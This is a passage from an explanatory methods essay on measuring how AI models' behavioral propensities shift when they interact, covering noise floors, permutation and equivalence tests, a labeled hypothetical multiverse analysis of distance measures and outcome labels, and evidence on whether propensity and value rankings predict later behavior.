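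*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) uses a measure with this bias. Each agent has weights for five reasoning strategies, such as working step by step. In each of 20 rounds, an evaluator compares two of the agent's responses, and the agent raises the winning strategy's weight by 8% and lowers the losing strategy's weight by 4%. The contagion coefficient is the Euclidean distance between the old and new weights, divided by the length of the old weight vector.

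An evaluator that chose between strategies by coin toss would also change the weights. If the weights start equal and each round compares two different strategies, the update rule would then give an expected coefficient of about 0.16. The study reports coefficients from 0.157 to 0.352 and describes them as consistent propagation of preferences, but the lowest are about what coin tosses would produce.

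The study's control gives another reason for caution. Overall contagion was 1.498 when every evaluator had neutral instructions and 1.299 when evaluators had different preferences. The measure equals 1 when no agent influences another. Liu concludes that the agents' shared model matters more than their instructions. That may be right, but a run with an evaluator that chose by coin toss would show how much of either figure is due to chance.

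The noise floor can decide an outcome label. Suppose A stays at 0 while B moves from 1 to 0.7. If the researcher treats any movement below the floor as zero, the label depends on whether B's movement reaches the floor.

| Noise floor | B's movement of 0.3 | Remaining gap | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Counts | 0.7 | Contagion from A to B |
| 0.4 | Treated as zero | 1 | Stalemate |

The second row is labeled a stalemate only because the measurement was too imprecise to detect a move of 0.3. "No detectable change" would be a more accurate label. If the errors are independent, reducing the floor from 0.4 to 0.1 takes 16 times as many answers, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers.

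Noise can also change the label from contagion to compromise. Suppose B again moves by 0.3, while A stays the same but scores 0.15 instead of 0 on the second measurement. B's share of the movement falls from 100% to 67%, which is below the cut-off for contagion. Random error adds to both models' apparent movement, so it tends to make their shares more equal.

Collecting more answers does not remove systematic errors, such as a judge model scoring polite language as agreement. Liu and colleagues tested their judge by scoring 1,120 answers with 24 combinations of judge model, temperature and wording. The median standard deviation was 0.58 points out of 10, small compared with the shift of several points from their strongest pushes.

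Atif and colleagues had less reliable ratings. On 40 conversations, agreement between their judge and two human annotators was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Setting a noise floor for drift requires knowing how often the judge would change its own rating on a second reading, which this figure does not measure. For comparison, GPT-4.1 gave a different verdict on about 14% of moral dilemmas when Sachdeva and van Nuenen had it judge them again. If the value ratings varied nearly as much, drift of 2% to 7% would be hard to distinguish from no drift.

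### Testing whether anything changed

A researcher who has estimated the noise floor still has to choose a distance measure and a cut-off. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, argue that both choices can be arbitrary. They point out that KL divergence is asymmetric and that Wasserstein distance requires a defined spacing between the answers. Even when the measure is agreed, it is unclear whether an intermediate value is large without something to compare it with.

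They propose testing whether two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Their permutation test has four steps:

1. Calculate a statistic for how much the two sets differ. They use one based on the chi-squared test, which compares the count for each answer with the count expected if the sets had the same distribution.
2. Pool all the answers and deal them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
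3. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Find the share of shuffles that give a larger statistic than the real data. This is the p-value, and below 0.05 they conclude that the distributions differ.

They also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo imitate different groups of Americans on 498 contentious survey questions. For every group, the permutation test showed a difference on at least 75% of the questions. That model is long out of date, but the method would work for comparing any model's answers before and after an interaction.

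The permutation test has a built-in noise floor that corrects for the positive bias of distances, because the shuffled sets contain the same kind of sampling variation as the real ones. But the test assumes that answers are independent, and answers from the same debate may not be. If they aren't, the researcher should shuffle whole debates or swap the "before" and "after" labels within each one.

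Using the test still involves choosing a measure, because someone has to choose the statistic. Unlike the chi-squared statistic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic takes the order of the answers into account. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that other statistics might work better. The 0.05 threshold is also a convention, though it limits how often the test finds a difference when there is none.

A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a change. Suppose model A answers "yes" 30% of the time before a debate and 42% after it, while model B goes from 70% to 54%. A accounts for 43% of the measured movement, so the working rule labels the outcome a compromise. With 100 answers per measurement, the p-value is about 0.11 for A and 0.03 for B. Counting only significant changes would leave only B's and change the label to contagion. With 1,000 answers per measurement and the same percentages, both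 changes would be clearly significant.

With enough answers, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. In the games that Chang and colleagues studied, for example, some changes of only 0.02 in a trait score were significant at a strict threshold of 0.001. A significance test can support the claim that a model changed, or that two models still differ, but it cannot show whether the change or difference is large enough to matter.

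A non-significant result also does not establish a stalemate, because the sample may be too small to detect a change. To support that label, a researcher would need an equivalence test, which checks whether any change is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Choosing the margin requires a judgment about what size of change matters, so the researcher still has to decide what counts as a large distance.

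## One model pair under every measure: testing whether a label holds

A researcher who labels an outcome chooses a distance measure, a set of weights and the cut-offs. To test whether the label holds, the researcher can apply every reasonable combination to the same profiles.

Suppose a researcher scores two models from −3 to +3 on risk aversion, cooperativeness and the need for power. Model A starts at (3, 1, 0), so it is extremely cautious, slightly cooperative and neutral about power. Model B starts at (−1, 2, 2), so it is slightly reckless, more cooperative than A and fairly keen on power. After they interact, both are at (2, 2, 1). The pair and all the labels below are made up.

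### Five measures, two labels

The models finish with identical profiles, so the remaining gap is zero under every measure and the outcome cannot be a stalemate. The table shows the results of applying the rest of the working rule with equal weights.

| Distance | A's movement | B's movement | Detour ratio | B's share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-block | 3 | 4 | 1 | 57% | Compromise |
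| Euclidean | 1.73 | 3.16 | 1.07 | 65% | Compromise |
| Angle | 32.5° | 63.6° | 1.00 | 66% | Compromise |
| Squared Euclidean | 3 | 10 | 0.62 | 77% | Contagion from A to B |
| Cosine | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 78% | Contagion from A to B |

The largest change is B's three-point rise in risk aversion. It makes up 3 of the 7 points of movement by city-block distance, but 9 of the 13 by squared Euclidean distance. Cosine distance has a similar effect because it grows roughly with the square of the angle.

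Taken one at a time, the three propensities give three different labels.

| Propensity | A | B | B's share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 3 to 2 | −1 to 2 | 75% | Contagion from A to B |
| Cooperativeness | 1 to 2 | 2 to 2 | 0% | Contagion from B to A |
| Need for power | 0 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 50% | Compromise |

B's overall share by city-block distance is the average of these three shares, weighted by how much the models moved on each propensity (4, 1 and 2 points). The overall label, "compromise", therefore combines influence in both directions. Someone deploying model B would probably want to know that it became much more cautious and somewhat less interested in power, but the single label doesn't show either change.

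### Two more sets of weights and a second cut-off

Suppose the researcher also doubles the risk aversion scores and, separately, the cooperativeness scores. The table shows B's share of the movement in each case.

| Distance | Equal weights | Risk aversion doubled | Cooperativeness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-block | 57% | 64% | 50% |
| Euclidean | 65% | 71% | 56% |
| Angle | 66% | 82% | 56% |
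| Squared Euclidean | 77% | 86% | 63% |
| Cosine | 78% | 94% | 61% |

No detour ratio exceeds 1.15, so none of these outcomes is a novel norm. With the usual cut-off of 75% for contagion, ten of the fifteen combinations give a compromise and five give contagion from A to B. A cut-off of 80% is at least as good a fit for the idea that one model does "nearly all the moving", and it gives twelve compromises and three cases of contagion.

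Of the 30 settings, 22 give a compromise. The other eight all use squared Euclidean distance, cosine distance, or the angle with risk aversion doubled. City-block and Euclidean distance give a compromise every time, and so does every measure when cooperativeness counts double. Raising the cut-off changes only two labels, so the measure and the weights matter more here.

### Running all the defensible analyses

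This exercise is a small multiverse analysis, a method that *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016) introduced in psychology. Researchers must exclude, transform and code raw data before analyzing them, and each step may have several reasonable options. The paper proposes analyzing every data set these options produce, instead of picking one.

Its example is a study of how fertility affects women's religiosity and political attitudes. The original researchers had reported opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. Choices such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile led to 120 versions of the first data set, and the difference in the effect on religiosity was statistically significant in only 7 of them.

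A multiverse analysis can also show which choice matters most. In a second sample, the result for attitudes to social issues depended mainly on how to classify women who were dating or involved with only one partner. Nearly every version of the analysis that counted them as single gave a significant result, and none that counted them as in a relationship did. A clearer survey question would have removed this ambiguity.

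Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a closely related method, specification-curve analysis, in three steps:

1. List every reasonable specification, meaning every combination of analytic choices that fits the theory, should be statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another.
2. Run them all and plot the results in order of size, marking which choices produced each one.
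3. Test whether the results as a whole are consistent with there being no effect.

They applied it to a claim that hurricanes with more feminine names cause more deaths because people take them less seriously. Combining the options for decisions such as which storms to leave out and how to measure a name's femininity gave 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 of those were statistically significant.

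For the third step, Simonsohn and colleagues used a permutation test. They shuffled the names among the hurricanes and reran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set.

A researcher with many debates between two models could adapt this step to test whether one model tends to move more than the other. For each shuffle, the researcher would randomly swap the two models' movements within each debate and recalculate the average share under every setting. A single pair of profiles, like the one above, is not enough for this test.

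### Why a count of settings is not a probability

The figure of 22 out of 30 is a share of the settings, not a 73% chance that the outcome was a compromise. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn against reading such a share as a probability. They call this an "illusion of probability", a term from an earlier survey of multiverse reports. The settings may not be equally likely to be correct, and they are not independent. If ten settings share a mistaken assumption, their agreement comes from that mistake.

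Rohrer and colleagues describe the alternative of treating any result that occurs in a justified setting as possible, however rare. The example then shows only that both compromise and contagion are possible. They acknowledge that researchers rarely find this approach attractive, since it often leaves the question unanswered.

The count is also easy to manipulate. If the researcher adds seven more sets of weights, which multiply the risk-aversion scores by 3 through 9, the total becomes 100 settings, of which 50 give a compromise and 50 give contagion. The models' behavior is the same, and the new settings add almost no information.

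Padding can happen without intent to mislead. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that five choices with two options each produce 32 combinations. If one option is better justified for every choice, only one of the 32 combinations (3%) uses the better option throughout.

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the danger of indiscriminate analysis with simulated data in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. An analysis that included 1,216 specifications indiscriminately gave a median effect of 0.01, so a researcher who trusted the median would have concluded that there was no effect. After assessing each choice on statistical and causal grounds, they kept two separate sets of six specifications, together about 1% of the original number.

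Their answer to the padding problem is that researchers must justify each option with evidence or theory. *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis by Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), counts an analysis as defensible if it could survive peer review as the only one in the study. The guide applies this test to whole combinations of options, because two options may each be reasonable but not work together.

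Squared Euclidean distance does badly on this test when the working rule includes a detour ratio, because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. It also nearly duplicates ordinary Euclidean distance with a cut-off of 63% instead of 75%. Cosine distance also fails the triangle inequality, and it nearly duplicates the angle. Leaving both out reduces the example to 18 settings, of which 16 give a compromise. The two exceptions use the angle with risk aversion doubled.

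But a critic could object that anyone who wanted the label "compromise" would have found a reason to drop those two measures after seeing the table. The justification is much more convincing if the researcher publishes the list of settings before running them. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole set in advance, and Short and colleagues recommend it too. Registering a single analysis would prevent the researcher from choosing a favorable result, but wouldn't show whether the result depended on an arbitrary choice.

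Registering the list in advance does not settle disagreements about what belongs on it. Rohrer and colleagues cite two teams that ran specification-curve analyses on the same data about adolescents' well-being and technology use. One concluded that any association was small. The other disputed some of the first team's decisions and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

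Some options also suit different questions, and Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend analyzing those separately. City-block and Euclidean distance are one such pair, as the trade between honesty and deference showed. A researcher should report the label under each instead of including both in one count. In this example, both distances give the label "compromise."

For some choices, a proof can replace the count. Under city-block or Euclidean distance, no set of positive weights makes this outcome contagion from A to B, because B's share reaches 75% only if risk aversion is the only propensity with any weight. With city-block distance and equal weights on the other two propensities, the outcome becomes contagion from B to A only if cooperativeness has at least ten times their weight. These results cover every set of weights, so adding more settings cannot change them.

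### What survives a change of scale

Weights stretch or shrink a whole scale evenly, but a researcher may doubt that the steps within a scale are equal. An order-preserving recoding replaces the scores with new numbers but keeps higher scores higher. Some findings hold under every such recoding.

On risk aversion, A starts at 3, B starts at −1 and both end at 2. The end point lies between the two starts, and any order-preserving recoding keeps it there. It is also closer to A's start than to B's, but such a recoding can change that. If nothing can override a bias of 3, a researcher might consider it far more serious than a bias of 2 and record it as 11. A then moves 9, from 11 to 2, while B still moves 3. A now accounts for 75% of the movement, so the label changes from "contagion from A to B" to "contagion from B to A".

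The table shows which findings about the pair survive three kinds of recoding.

| Finding | Same shift or stretch for all scales | A different stretch for each scale | Any order-preserving recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models end with the same scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On every scale, the end point lies between the starts or at one of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only A moved on cooperativeness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
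| B made 75% of the movement on risk aversion | Yes | Yes | No |
| B made 57% of the movement overall, by city-block distance | Yes | No | No |
| B made 66% of the movement overall, by angle | Only without a shift | No | No |

The contagion label is more secure for cooperativeness than for risk aversion. On cooperativeness, A adopted B's score and B did not move, so B's share of the movement is zero however the scores are spaced. In real data, measurement noise makes it harder to show that a model did not move.

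The second finding in the table also means that no order-preserving recoding can turn this outcome into a novel norm under city-block distance. Under Euclidean distance, the detour ratio changes with the scale, rising from 1.07 to 1.15 when cooperativeness counts double.

The partial agreement label is less robust. If two models move towards each other without meeting, the gap shrinks under any order-preserving recoding, but the spacing between scale points determines whether it shrinks enough to avoid the stalemate label, as in the five-point survey example.

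A finding that fails the strictest test can still be sound if there are good reasons to trust the scale. Adding 4 to every score, so that the scale runs from 1 to 7, changes B's share from 66% to 65% by angle and from 78% to 77% by cosine distance. Neither label changes for this pair, but the same shift can change the label for other pairs.

### Whether a measure predicts later behavior

Recoding a scale shows which conclusions depend on its spacing, but not which spacing is right. A researcher needs evidence from outside the profiles to decide that, such as what the models do later. If one measure predicts later behavior better than another, that is a reason to prefer the labels based on it.

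Some evidence suggests that propensity scores help predict whether a model will succeed. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested classifiers with and without propensities as inputs, using twelve models and six existing benchmarks, including questions from the LSAT and SAT.

Accuracy here means AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On benchmarks the classifier had not seen in training, adding propensities raised the average AUROC by 0.019, with an improvement for ten of the twelve models (p = 0.0068). On new items from benchmarks it had seen, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.38).

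Adding propensities sometimes made predictions worse. In the earlier test with unanswerable questions, adding four propensities lowered the AUROC for Qwen 3-4B-I from 0.629 to 0.586 when its instructions pushed it towards withholding answers.

These results show that propensities can improve prediction, but the benefit is modest and uneven. They give no reason to prefer one distance measure over another, because the classifiers used ratings of the test items and never compared two models' profiles.

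Rankings of models' values provide a second kind of evidence. Tim, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, used a public dataset of 43,960 questions, each of which sets two values against each other. He fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value $i$ a strength $\theta_i$. Apart from a correction for questions worded to favor one side, the probability that a language model expresses value $i$ more strongly than value $j$ is

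$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Tim fitted the strengths on 90% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right 62.4% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 88.1% of the time for xAI's Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models have since replaced both, but the variation between models suggests that a value ranking may profile some models well and others poorly.

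He then checked whether the rankings carried over to longer conversations, using four models whose rankings had predicted well and 20 pairs of values. Within a single model, the rankings usually predicted which value it would express more. Differences between models are more relevant to outcome labels, but the rankings predicted these differences for only some pairs of models.

Predictions were more reliable when the difference in strength was large. Both Grok-4 and GPT-4.1-mini rank "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint", but the difference is 7.10 for Grok-4 and only 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini. The formula converts these differences to probabilities of 99.9% and 85%. The size of a preference therefore seems to matter, which is weak evidence against measures that keep only the order or direction of a profile.

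The rankings failed to predict refusals. Tim took requests that models sometimes refuse and reworded them to express values a model ranked highly, expecting the model to refuse less often. The rewording generally made no difference. He suggests that training may instill something like hard rules that override other values. If so, even an accurate profile of values would not predict behavior where a rule applies. The failure is not conclusive, since he describes the work as an interim note and the handwritten part of this test used only ten requests.

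Neither study compared distance measures, but the constructed pair shows how such a comparison could work. Suppose both models face new tasks, and B decides differently from before on 20% of them. If the share of changed decisions is proportional to distance, A's decisions should have changed on 15% of the tasks by city-block distance, 11% by Euclidean distance and 6% by squared Euclidean distance. A researcher would then check which measure's predictions were closest over many pairs of models. The tasks would have to cover all three propensities, because tasks that mainly involve risk would favor measures that emphasize B's large change in risk aversion.

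The share of movement depends on ratios, so the researcher has to check whether a model that moved twice as far by a given measure changed about twice as many decisions. Checking only whether models that moved further also changed more decisions would not be enough. Euclidean and squared Euclidean distance would do equally well on that test because they rank all movements in the same order, yet they give different labels here.
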